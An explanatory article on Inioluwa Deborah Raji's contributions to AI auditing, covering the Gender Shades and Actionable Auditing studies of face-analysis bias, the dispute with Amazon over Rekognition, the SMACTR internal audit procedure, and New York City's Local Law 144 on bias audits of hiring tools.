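# Inioluwa Deborah Raji's influence on AI auditing, and the criticisms of audits

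## Who is Deborah Raji, and what is an AI audit?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji is a Nigerian-Canadian computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to check artificial intelligence (AI) systems and hold someone responsible for what the checks find. Since 2019 she has co-written a series of papers on what an AI audit is, who should carry one out and what makes one work. Recent research still builds on them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), a paper on what auditors need from AI companies, lists two of them first in its references, a 2020 framework for audits inside a company and a 2024 survey of the audit field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks, cites three of her papers, although she already had a connection to the project as a co-author of the 2025 edition.

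Almost all of this work is joint, and on several of the papers she is not the first author.

### What counts as an AI audit

An AI audit is an independent assessment of a named AI system against stated expectations, made so that someone can hold someone else accountable. This is close to the formal definition in *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a paper on which Raji is the last of five authors.

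Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to sort job applications, and the vendor promises that it treats men and women alike. A tester who had no part in building the software runs old applications from 100 men and 100 women through it. It passes 50 of the men and 35 of the women, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. The software therefore fails the four-fifths rule, a common yardstick for hiring in the United States, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. The tester reports this to the chain, which can demand a fix or stop using the software.

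Under the definition used by Birhane and four colleagues, an independent auditor works separately from the engineers who built the system, but may be employed by the same company. The audit must target a specific system, ideally one in real use, so a study of a hypothetical model that the researchers trained themselves does not qualify. A widely used open-source program can stand in for a commercial product that outsiders cannot access. One group of auditors examined Proctorio, which supervises online exams, through the open-source software underneath it. The expectations against which a system is judged can be as loose as a company's published AI principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. The assessment must also have a purpose beyond knowledge, so Birhane and her colleagues left out many academic papers on fairness that did not, even implicitly, connect their measurements to a judgement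 about a particular system.

Under this definition, an auditor can test for bias, but also whether a product works at all, is safe or complies with the law. The audit can take place before release, during a redesign or after millions of people have started using the product. It usually has four stages. The auditor finds out what harm to look for, decides what standard to apply, runs the tests and takes the results to people who can act on them. The arithmetic in the supermarket example is only the third stage.

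Raji's wording has shifted a little over the years. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), written with the Stanford legal scholars Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, describes an audit as a comparison of a product's actual behaviour with clearly stated expectations, standards and claims. It distinguishes audits from impact assessments, which ask broader and more open-ended questions about what a system will do to people. Her 2026 talks use a looser definition. The abstract for her March lecture, *Beyond the Benchmarking Paradigm* (University of Toronto Department of Computer Science, 2026), defines auditing as the independent evaluation of deployed AI systems. The notice for her April talk, *EECS Special Seminar* (MIT EECS, 2026), adds that auditors determine how the systems behave, what risks they pose and whether they meet their objectives. Asking what risks systems pose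 includes some of the open-ended inquiry that the 2022 paper excluded, but "deployed" is narrower than the 2024 definition, which covers tests before release. The newer definition doesn't mention accountability, though the rest of the MIT abstract is largely about connecting audit results to legal and organisational consequences.

### Two ways of sorting auditors

People in the field classify audits in two ways, and the labels often cause confusion. One way is by the auditor's relationship to the company whose product is being audited. As Raji and colleagues describe it, a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products. A contractual partner, or someone the partner hires, conducts a second-party audit, as when a city buys facial recognition software and checks it for bias under the purchase contract. An ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit, usually against standards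 set in advance. Their examples of third-party auditors are the US Food and Drug Administration, when it examines a medical AI tool before it reaches the market, and Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar.

The other scheme asks about contracts. An internal auditor has a contractual relationship with the audited organisation and an external auditor has none.

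Sources differ on how to classify a consultant whom a software vendor pays to audit its product. Many people would call this a third-party audit because the consultant is a separate firm. Raji and colleagues note that it may still not count as external oversight because the vendor pays for it, and under the 2024 definition the consultant is clearly an internal auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits in the European Union, classifies such contractors, including the "big four" consulting companies, as second-party auditors. *Outsider Oversight* is not entirely consistent on this point, since its discussion of conflicts of interest in first- and second-party audits includes a hired consultant, ORCAA, which audited the hiring-software company HireVue.

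| Who does the checking | By party | By contract |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own AI ethics team | First | Internal |
| A customer checking a product under its purchase contract | Second | Internal |
| A consultant whom the company pays | Third in common usage, second in some papers | Internal |
| A regulator with no contract | Third | External |
| A journalist, academic or campaign group acting unasked | By convention no audit at all; in Raji's later usage, an audit | External |

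In 2022, Raji and her co-authors credited journalists, academics and non-profits with exposing weaknesses in AI systems. They also observed that such work does not conventionally count as an audit, but the 2024 definition includes it.

The contract test is preferable because it tracks auditors' incentives. Birhane and colleagues write that an internal auditor typically tries to limit the company's liability and check compliance, and that the company often chooses and pays the auditor. External auditors choose their own targets on behalf of the people a system affects, but they have poor access to information, and companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods. The test's labels can also differ from the law's. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires audits by "independent auditors", and the 2024 paper gives these as its example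 of internal audits. For the HireVue case, Raji and her 2022 co-authors argue that a company that controls publication can manipulate even a hired consultant's work.

The 2022 paper treats the division into three parties as an existing convention, but Raji's work helped spread it in AI policy. The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, adopted the classification and cited *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) for it. This documents her influence, though Raji had been a fellow at AI Now. The three authors put limited faith in the labels. They warned that without common standards or a clear picture of what auditors do, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that someone has audited a system, whichever party did it, and that such claims may make harm worse.

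### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) drew Raji into auditing. The study tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Joy Buolamwini was then at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research.

They began with the benchmarks, the fixed sets of test examples on which developers score their systems. Two standard collections of faces were mostly of lighter-skinned people, 79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still score well. The two researchers built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries for their range of skin tones and for having many women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale,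 and the researchers called the lower three points lighter and the upper three darker. The new benchmark was roughly balanced: 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three disclosed its training data, so this was a black-box audit, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. The last column below shows the error gap, the difference in error rates between the groups that a product serves worst and best.

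| Error rate (%) | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Error gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 33.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 34.4 |

All three look usable on the overall figures, but much less so when the results are broken down by both sex and skin type. Splitting by sex alone or skin type alone would have hidden part of the problem, because Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men and very badly on darker-skinned women.

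Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked at South Africa separately, where the pictures were consistently good and the parliament included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members. They did this because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, and blur or odd poses might have caused the errors. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on South African men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that skin tone itself might not explain the errors, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. They also acknowledged that a choice between "male" and "female" is a crude account of gender, and that formal portraits are an easy test, so errors on everyday photographs would probably be higher.

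This work clearly fits the 2024 definition of an audit, but it doesn't fit the convention that Raji and her colleagues described in 2022, because nobody had commissioned the two researchers to do it.

Raji was not an author of *Gender Shades*, and its acknowledgements thank only the dermatologist. She did have some part in the wider project, since the press page for MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* lists her under "Data Opps", presumably data operations. According to Innovators Under 35's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji* (2020), a profile from MIT Technology Review's yearly list of young innovators, she compiled the data set and helped run the audits. The dates make that role hard to pin down. The same profile places her first message to Buolamwini some months into an internship that followed her third year of university. She had enrolled in 2014, so she would have written after the tests of spring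 2017. She first became an author on the follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which tested the same companies again and added Amazon and Kairos.

### From Clarifai to Berkeley

The internship was at Clarifai, a machine-learning start-up, where Raji worked on a model that flagged indecent images for clients. It flagged pictures of people of colour far more often than pictures of white people. She traced the fault to the training data, which used pornography as examples of indecent images and stock photographs as examples of safe ones. The people in the pornography were more diverse, so the model came to associate dark skin with indecency. Clarifai kept using the model, according to Innovators Under 35, and colleagues told her that data was hard enough to get without worrying about diversity. She found no support inside the company, so she sent her code and results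 to Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against bias in AI. Raji began the follow-up study with Buolamwini at the Media Lab in the summer of 2018.

Raji's next jobs involved both internal and external audits. Her CV lists a research mentorship with Google's Ethical AI team from June 2018 to November 2019. She worked with Margaret Mitchell and others on a standard form for documenting models, and co-led the design of an internal audit procedure with checks at each stage of a product's development. She also saw how slowly a large company changes its habits, and came to think that external audits could hold companies to account in ways internal ones could not. She also held fellowships outside the industry. She began one at the Partnership on AI in June 2019, where she worked on transparency and benchmarking standards, and another at AI Now in October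 2019. In October 2020 she began a fellowship at the Algorithmic Justice League, where she worked on systems through which people could report harms for auditors to investigate.

Raji started her doctorate at Berkeley in 2021, with Benjamin Recht as her adviser. While studying, she held a fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and led its small team working on open-source tools for auditors from 2022 to 2025. She found legal collaborators for her work on audit regulation through a fellowship under Daniel Ho at Stanford's RegLab. By 2026 she had left Mozilla. Her website describes her as a Berkeley researcher and an academic fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American civil rights coalition. In April 2026 she was still completing her doctorate, and her CV listed 2026 as the year she expected to finish.

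### Awards, and what they can show

MIT Technology Review put Raji on its Innovators Under 35 list in 2020, and Forbes put her on its 30 Under 30 list in 2021. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gave Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji a joint 2020 Pioneer Award for their work on racial bias in AI. The public can submit nominations for the award (EFF, 2020). Fellow researchers have also given her papers best-paper awards at an AI ethics conference in 2019 and a machine-learning security conference in 2024.

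Raji received her widest recognition in September 2023, when TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that she was listed in the "thinkers" category. In the accompanying profile, *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, TIME credited her with developing ways to audit AI systems from inside and outside the companies that make them. It mentioned the internal assessment process at Google, her collaboration with the Algorithmic Justice League on the Gender Shades project, and her search at Mozilla for open-source tools that officials and affected people could use. The profile did not distinguish the 2018 study from the follow-up, so a reader could easily think she had written both.

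Jacobs (2023), the magazine's editor in chief, writes in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* that editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, then cut the hundreds of nominations to 100. They interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Jacobs mentions no scoring and no test of whether a nominee's work had changed anything. The stated aim was to cover a range of people, from industry leaders to those grappling with the ethics of AI.

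Such a list is decent evidence that well-placed people thought highly of Raji in 2023. Showing that a company repaired a product or a legislator rewrote a bill because of her work would require records from the company or the legislature. Profiles tend not to separate her reputation from these effects. MIT Technology Review describes the 2019 follow-up, then immediately reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology added a test for racial bias to its evaluation of facial recognition later that year, but it offers nothing to connect the two except the order of events.

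## What did her studies contribute to audit research?

When Raji arrived at the Media Lab in the summer of 2018, researchers knew little about whether outside audits made companies change anything. She used *Gender Shades* as a case to study this question. As lead author of *Actionable Auditing*, she and Buolamwini described the earlier study's approach to the companies, then retested the companies' products on the same photographs.

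### Notice, names and a retest

Raji and Buolamwini proposed a general procedure for disclosing audit results, which they called "coordinated bias disclosure". It was based on the release of *Gender Shades*, which had roughly followed the practice in computer security. Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. On 19 December 2017, Microsoft, IBM and Face++ received a copy of the *Gender Shades* paper that named no company. The New York Times reported the study on 9 February 2018 and linked to a version that did name them. Buolamwini presented it at FAT* two weeks later, along with updated results from IBM.

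Raji and her coauthors also argued for naming several competing companies in the same audit. Some earlier auditors had kept vendors anonymous, so the public didn't know which companies to pressure, and others had named only one. When an audit names several companies, one that fixes its product makes the others look worse, and journalists are more likely to cover the results.

Buolamwini and Gebru had tested the products through the interface that the companies sell to app developers, so they did not need the companies' cooperation. This also reduced the legal risk, since auditors who use a product in unadvertised ways may breach its terms of service or American computer-misuse law. A fault in a product sold this way can pass into every app that relies on it.

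This whole design came from the 2018 study. Raji and Buolamwini described it in a way that other auditors could follow, and checked whether it had worked.

They ran the check on 21 August 2018, on the current products of the three original companies and on those of Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. Their measure was subgroup error:

subgroup error = wrong answers for the group ÷ faces in the group for which the product gave an answer

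IBM's product misclassified 46 of 271 darker-skinned women (16.97%) and one of 385 lighter-skinned men (0.26%), a gap of 16.71 percentage points. The calculation excludes faces that a product failed to detect, so a product that often misses darker-skinned faces can look more accurate than it is.

| Company | Error gap, May 2017 (points) | Error gap, August 2018 (points) | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 (%) |
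|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | 16.97 |
| Kairos | no test | 22.50 | 22.50 |
| Amazon | no test | 31.37 | 31.37 |

Overall error also fell at the three original companies, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement for the worst-served group did not reduce overall accuracy. All five products still did worst on darker-skinned women.

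### Did the audit cause the repairs?

IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ a day after Microsoft. The best evidence that the audit influenced IBM and Microsoft is that both companies referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Raji and Buolamwini found no such statement from Face++ in English-language sources, but they did not search Chinese media.

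The pattern of the improvements is also consistent with the audit having prompted them. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 for lighter-skinned men. But the products had made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men in 2017, so any general improvement would have shown up mainly in the other groups.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker than it looks because nobody had tested their products in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the targeted audit had improved the products it named far more than the others. But Amazon's product could have improved as quickly as Microsoft's from a worse starting point and still produced the same August figures. Separating the audit's effect from general progress in the technology would require results for both sets of companies at both dates.

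Amazon and Kairos had also received outside attention in the meantime. The two researchers chose Kairos because it had already engaged publicly with *Gender Shades*, and Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police. Buolamwini wrote to Amazon in June 2018, two months before the retest, in a letter quoted by FedScoop.

The researchers had kept their collection of test portraits private, but the 2018 paper explained how to rebuild it. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that a company could therefore have tuned its product to official portraits without improving it on other photographs.

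A revised version of the paper appeared in 2023. According to a commentary printed with it, the study does not prove that the audits caused the companies' response. The retest did show that companies could fix most of the errors within months. Microsoft's gap shrank to 1.52 percentage points on the same pictures, which makes poor image quality a weak explanation for the original gap.

### The dispute with Amazon

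The paper won the best student paper award at a January 2019 conference on AI ethics that Amazon had helped to sponsor, according to The Varsity's *U of T undergraduate co-wins prestigious research award at AIES conference* (2019). Amazon strongly objected to the paper, for which Raji and Buolamwini had tested its product Rekognition. Matt Wood, the general manager of AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a blog post AWS published a day after the findings reached the press.

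Wood mainly objected that they had tested the wrong feature. Facial analysis guesses attributes such as gender or a smile from one picture. Facial recognition matches a face against other faces, which is how police want to use it. Wood wrote that the two rely on different technology and different training data. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the same argument. Its *Note to Press* (2019) also criticised newspapers for confusing the two, and denied that police use software to determine anyone's gender.

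Raji had drawn the connection herself in the University of Toronto's *Study by U of T Engineering student, MIT takes aim at biased*, warning that the errors on Black faces "could lead to misidentification of suspects". Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises Buolamwini's reply to Wood, in which she argued that every system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) later told a US House committee that recognition is one of several related face-analysis tasks, and that lawmakers should regulate them all.

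Wood was right that the retest did not measure matching, and Raji's warning needed separate evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provided some later in 2019, when it tested 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The test did not include Rekognition, so the results support the concern about the industry but do not show whether it applies to Amazon's product.

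The two sides also disagreed about confidence scores. Rekognition attaches a score to each guess, and AWS recommended ignoring guesses below 99% where a mistake could hurt someone. Raji and Buolamwini had accepted whichever label scored higher. This choice can matter a lot. When IBM ran its own version of the test and counted only answers above 99%, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, against the 16.97% in the retest. (ITIF quotes the same two numbers, but wrongly presents the higher one as a result of the original study.)

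Buolamwini replied that a system can be wrong even when it reports high confidence, and that customers often don't change the settings. Her example was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition and told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. The office later added that officers treated the results only as leads. A strict threshold can also hide unequal service. If most of the discarded answers concern darker-skinned women, the product works less well for them, even though its published error rate is low.

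Wood also objected that the researchers had used an old version, since AWS had made major improvements in November 2018. AWS tested the new version itself on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version, and noted that AWS had said too little about its test images for anyone to judge the result.

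Michael Punke, AWS's vice-president for public policy, made a similar complaint about outside testers in *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*, writing that they had refused to release their data and test settings. His complaint was fair with regard to the portraits, which the researchers had not shared with any company. But AWS did not release its 12,000 images either, so neither side could repeat the other's test.

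Other researchers mostly supported Raji and Buolamwini. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports an open letter from 26 of them, including Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. They defended the study, said that Wood and Punke had misrepresented it, and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Metz and Singer's *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* notes that some signatories worked for Amazon's competitors, including Google and Microsoft. Amazon suspended police use in June 2020, during the protests for racial equity, when IBM and Microsoft also announced restrictions.

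### Companies repair what auditors test

The next study partly supported Wood's claim that Rekognition had improved. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) found that Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed the gap between groups on gender classification, but their gaps on estimating age from a photograph were 29.47 and 29.10 points.

The evidence suggests that the companies fixed gender classification, the task that *Gender Shades* and *Actionable Auditing* had publicised, and neglected the rest of the product. But no earlier test had covered age estimation, so nobody knows whether the gaps between groups on that task had stayed the same or had once been larger. Age may also be harder to judge from a picture than gender, although that alone would not explain why a product does so much worse for one group than for another.

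*Actionable Auditing* recommended a narrow test with a clear result because companies can act on it. But a company can also pass a narrow test by fixing only what the test measures, then advertise the product as fair. Raji and Buolamwini accepted this criticism in their 2023 revision, where they warned that companies may tailor their improvements to the particular groups and tasks in an audit.

*Saving Face* also raised concerns about the people in the photographs. To test how well a product handles darker-skinned women, an auditor needs many pictures of them, preferably labelled with skin type and gender. Collecting these pictures exposes the people the audit is meant to protect, often without their consent. *Gender Shades* limited the problem by using politicians, who are public figures and whose portraits were on government websites under permissive licences. Companies repairing their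 products have been less careful. IBM responded to the audit by building a large, more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs. The photographers had released the pictures under open licences, but the people in them had not agreed to their use in training face recognition. Government testers have the same problem. Buolamwini told Congress that NIST's test collections included police mugshots, photographs from visa applications and images of exploited children.

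Publishing an audit can also make the next one harder, because a black-box audit depends on someone being able to buy the product, and the vendor may restrict access. Raji and colleagues reported that IBM and Kairos did this after the audits. In her testimony, Buolamwini also complained that some vendors had responded to criticism by obstructing outside tests, and she asked Congress to protect researchers from prosecution under the computer-misuse law.

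### Auditing before release

An auditor inside the company can examine training data and design decisions as well as outputs, and can act before anyone gets hurt. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out a procedure for internal audits. Raji, then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, and Andrew Smart of Google contributed equally to the paper. The other seven authors were also at Google.

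Raji and her colleagues borrowed heavily from industries that are used to keeping records. Aircraft engineers list the ways a design could fail before they build it, and American law requires makers of medical devices to document each stage of design. The team's audit procedure is called SMACTR, which stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Every stage produces documents, which the team calls artifacts. They illustrated the procedure with an invented consultancy that has adopted five AI principles, including fairness and privacy, and has a client who wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

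During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could affect. The product team supplies the product's requirements and confirms which principles apply. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use, with input from outside experts and marginalised groups. They also write a social impact assessment that judges how serious any harm would be. At this stage the booth looks fairly harmless, since the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer.

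In the mapping stage, the auditors map everyone involved in building the product and interview them to produce a field study of how decisions were actually made. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists possible failures and their consequences. For the smile-detecting photo booth, the list includes autistic customers whose expressions the software may not read as smiles, and people from cultures where people don't smile for formal photographs.

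During **artifact collection**, the auditors use a checklist to check whether the developers' records are complete. The two most important records are the model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes where a data set came from and what is in it. The booth's model card warns against treating a smile as proof of happiness. Its datasheet shows that the training pictures, a public collection of celebrity faces called CelebA, include few older people. The datasheet in the paper also lists 85.8% of the faces as darker-skinned and 14.2% as lighter-skinned. These figures are reversed, which would lead an auditor who trusted them to look for the wrong weakness. The IBM figures that Buolamwini gave Congress put darker-skinned people at 14.2%.

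During testing, the auditors try to make the product fail in the ways they listed earlier, for instance with faces chosen to confuse the smile detector. They then fill in a risk chart that rates each failure by its likelihood and severity. In the example, the booth works less well for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with the fairness principle, and its handling of face images raises a privacy risk.

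In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and finish the risk analysis. They write a plan with the engineers to reduce the risks. They gather all the records into a design history file and summarise it in an audit report. The consultancy might retrain the detector on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on, and explain on the screen how the pictures are stored. It could then approve the booth. The team ran a second fictional product, a tool for predicting child abuse, through the same stages and concluded that the company might have to delay or abandon it.

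SMACTR's main contribution is a trail of records that others can follow later. An outside tester can show that a product fails on certain faces, while these records would also show who knew about the weakness and what they decided to do. The paper's two examples are fictional, so it shows how the procedure should work but offers no evidence that it improves real products. The company also decides which products to audit and writes the principles auditors use to judge them, and the procedure sets no limit on how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues conceded that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit could turn into reputation management. They saw internal audits as one part of a larger system that also needs outside checks.

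### Later use of the papers

Researchers still draw on both lines of work. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, an overview by a specialist in algorithmic accountability, Diakopoulos (2026) cites the SMACTR paper for the distinction between internal and external audits and for the idea that they complement each other. He cites the revised *Actionable Auditing* and *Who Audits the Auditors?* for the point that audits produce information which other people must then use. The SMACTR paper also cites his 2014 work on investigating black boxes. Diakopoulos is stricter about independence than Raji and her Google colleagues. He thinks the value of an internal audit depends on how much power and independence the auditing unit has, and he would call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

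Diakopoulos quotes a definition from *Auditing AI*, a 2026 book from MIT Press, in which an audit evaluates the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to a system. This is very close to the definition in *Outsider Oversight*, but the similar wording does not show that the book's definition came from Raji. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book, may differ from Raji on what counts as an audit. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), Metaxa describes AI audits as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals". That description fits *Actionable Auditing* but would exclude SMACTR, whose auditors begin with the company's own files.

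## How far did her work reach New York City's bias audit law and the EU AI Act?

By 2022, legislators had begun to require audits of the kind Raji had been studying. New York City's council passed a law on hiring software in late 2021, the same year the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Raji co-wrote two papers on audit policy in 2022, after the council's vote but while the city was still writing its detailed rules and the EU was still negotiating the act.

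### What auditors wanted

*Who Audits the Auditors?* is a survey of the people who audit AI systems, written by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Emma Harvey, Raji, Martha Czernuszenko and Buolamwini. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits, interviewed ten leading figures and sent a questionnaire to contacts at every organisation listed. They received 152 replies, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

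Nearly all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, 53% for high-stakes systems only and 42% for every AI system. Most (82%) also wanted mandatory disclosure of at least some results. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and only four supplied any results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. The sample leaned heavily towards the United States. Auditors also stand to gain business from a legal requirement, so their support is not surprising.

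The paper makes six recommendations to lawmakers and regulators:

- Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
- Notify people when an algorithm helps to make a decision about them.
- Require disclosure of key audit findings, so that others can review them.
- Consider real-world harm in audits, and set up standard ways to report it.
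- Involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm.
- Evaluate auditors formally, and consider accrediting them.

The last two were controversial among auditors, and 75 respondents ranked accreditation as their lowest priority. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define what an audit involves. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, feared that legal definitions would be too narrow.

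### Lessons from other industries

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes on five features to see how other industries had dealt with such questions. The schemes ranged from nursing home inspections to audits of company accounts.

| Feature | Evidence from other industries | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Under loose US guidance, companies' climate disclosures ranged from nothing at all to detailed emissions figures | Audit against a specific legal duty, and use reports of harm to choose targets |
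| Independence | Car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones | Have a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or pay auditors from a central fund |
| Access | Every third-party scheme gave auditors some confidential information | Give vetted auditors controlled access to systems and data |
| Professional standards | Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code | Train and accredit auditors |
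| Follow-up | Publishing food inspection results improved compliance in one study but not in others | Keep a register of audit reports, release summaries and repeat the audits |

The evidence on independence is the strongest. In a two-year randomised trial among factories in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and three other economists found that environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm they audited. The economists also assigned the auditors at random and had other people repeat some of their readings, so the change in payment may explain only part of the improvement.

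Raji and her co-authors also proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The board could discipline auditors and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit. Without such arrangements, they argued, a third-party audit may be little different from a company checking itself. They acknowledged that their evidence was selective and that the five features may depend on each other. Access, for example, may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent.

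### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote for jobs in the city. Most employers lease these tools from software vendors, which have no duties under the law, partly because the city has no power over companies based elsewhere.

An independent auditor must check the tool for bias each year, comparing its results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

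The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

A ratio of 0.75 falls short of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool unchanged. Other discrimination laws still apply, though, so publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which may be much less than a discrimination case would cost.

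Raji and colleagues complained that the council's proposal did not explain how to select and vet the "independent auditor". The final rules, issued in April 2023, partly dealt with this by barring auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the result. But the employer still hires the auditor, and the law doesn't require auditors to be accredited. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes the law as requiring third-party audits, although by the paper's own definition an auditor under contract is a second party.

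### How the law has worked

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, much as job-seekers might, with up to 30 minutes for each employer (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Most of the companies hire Cornell graduates or offer popular internships, so the sample may not represent employers of lower-paid workers.

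These low numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law, because a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no tool that counts, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

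For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit system. Interviewees said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a hiring tool. Auditors also struggled to get data from vendors, who didn't have to provide it. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split. Some of the researchers had taken part in the city's public consultation, so they weren't neutral, but most of the complaints they reported came from people who earn money from these audits.

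The interviews support Raji and her co-authors' concern about how auditors are selected and vetted. Some employers had another department do the audit and argued that this made it independent. Interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor could also sell advice to the client, and several wanted looser rules on independence because working closely with clients gave them better data. Raji and her co-authors had recommended the opposite, based on evidence that financial auditors do worse work when they hope to sell a client other services.

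Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched companies' websites for bias audits for more than a year. By early November 2024, they had found 116 audits in 44 published reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%.

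Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = number selected ÷ (number of applicants + number unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (number selected + number unknown) ÷ (number of applicants + number unknown)

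Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If the tool selected them all instead, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 50%, and the ratio would be 1.

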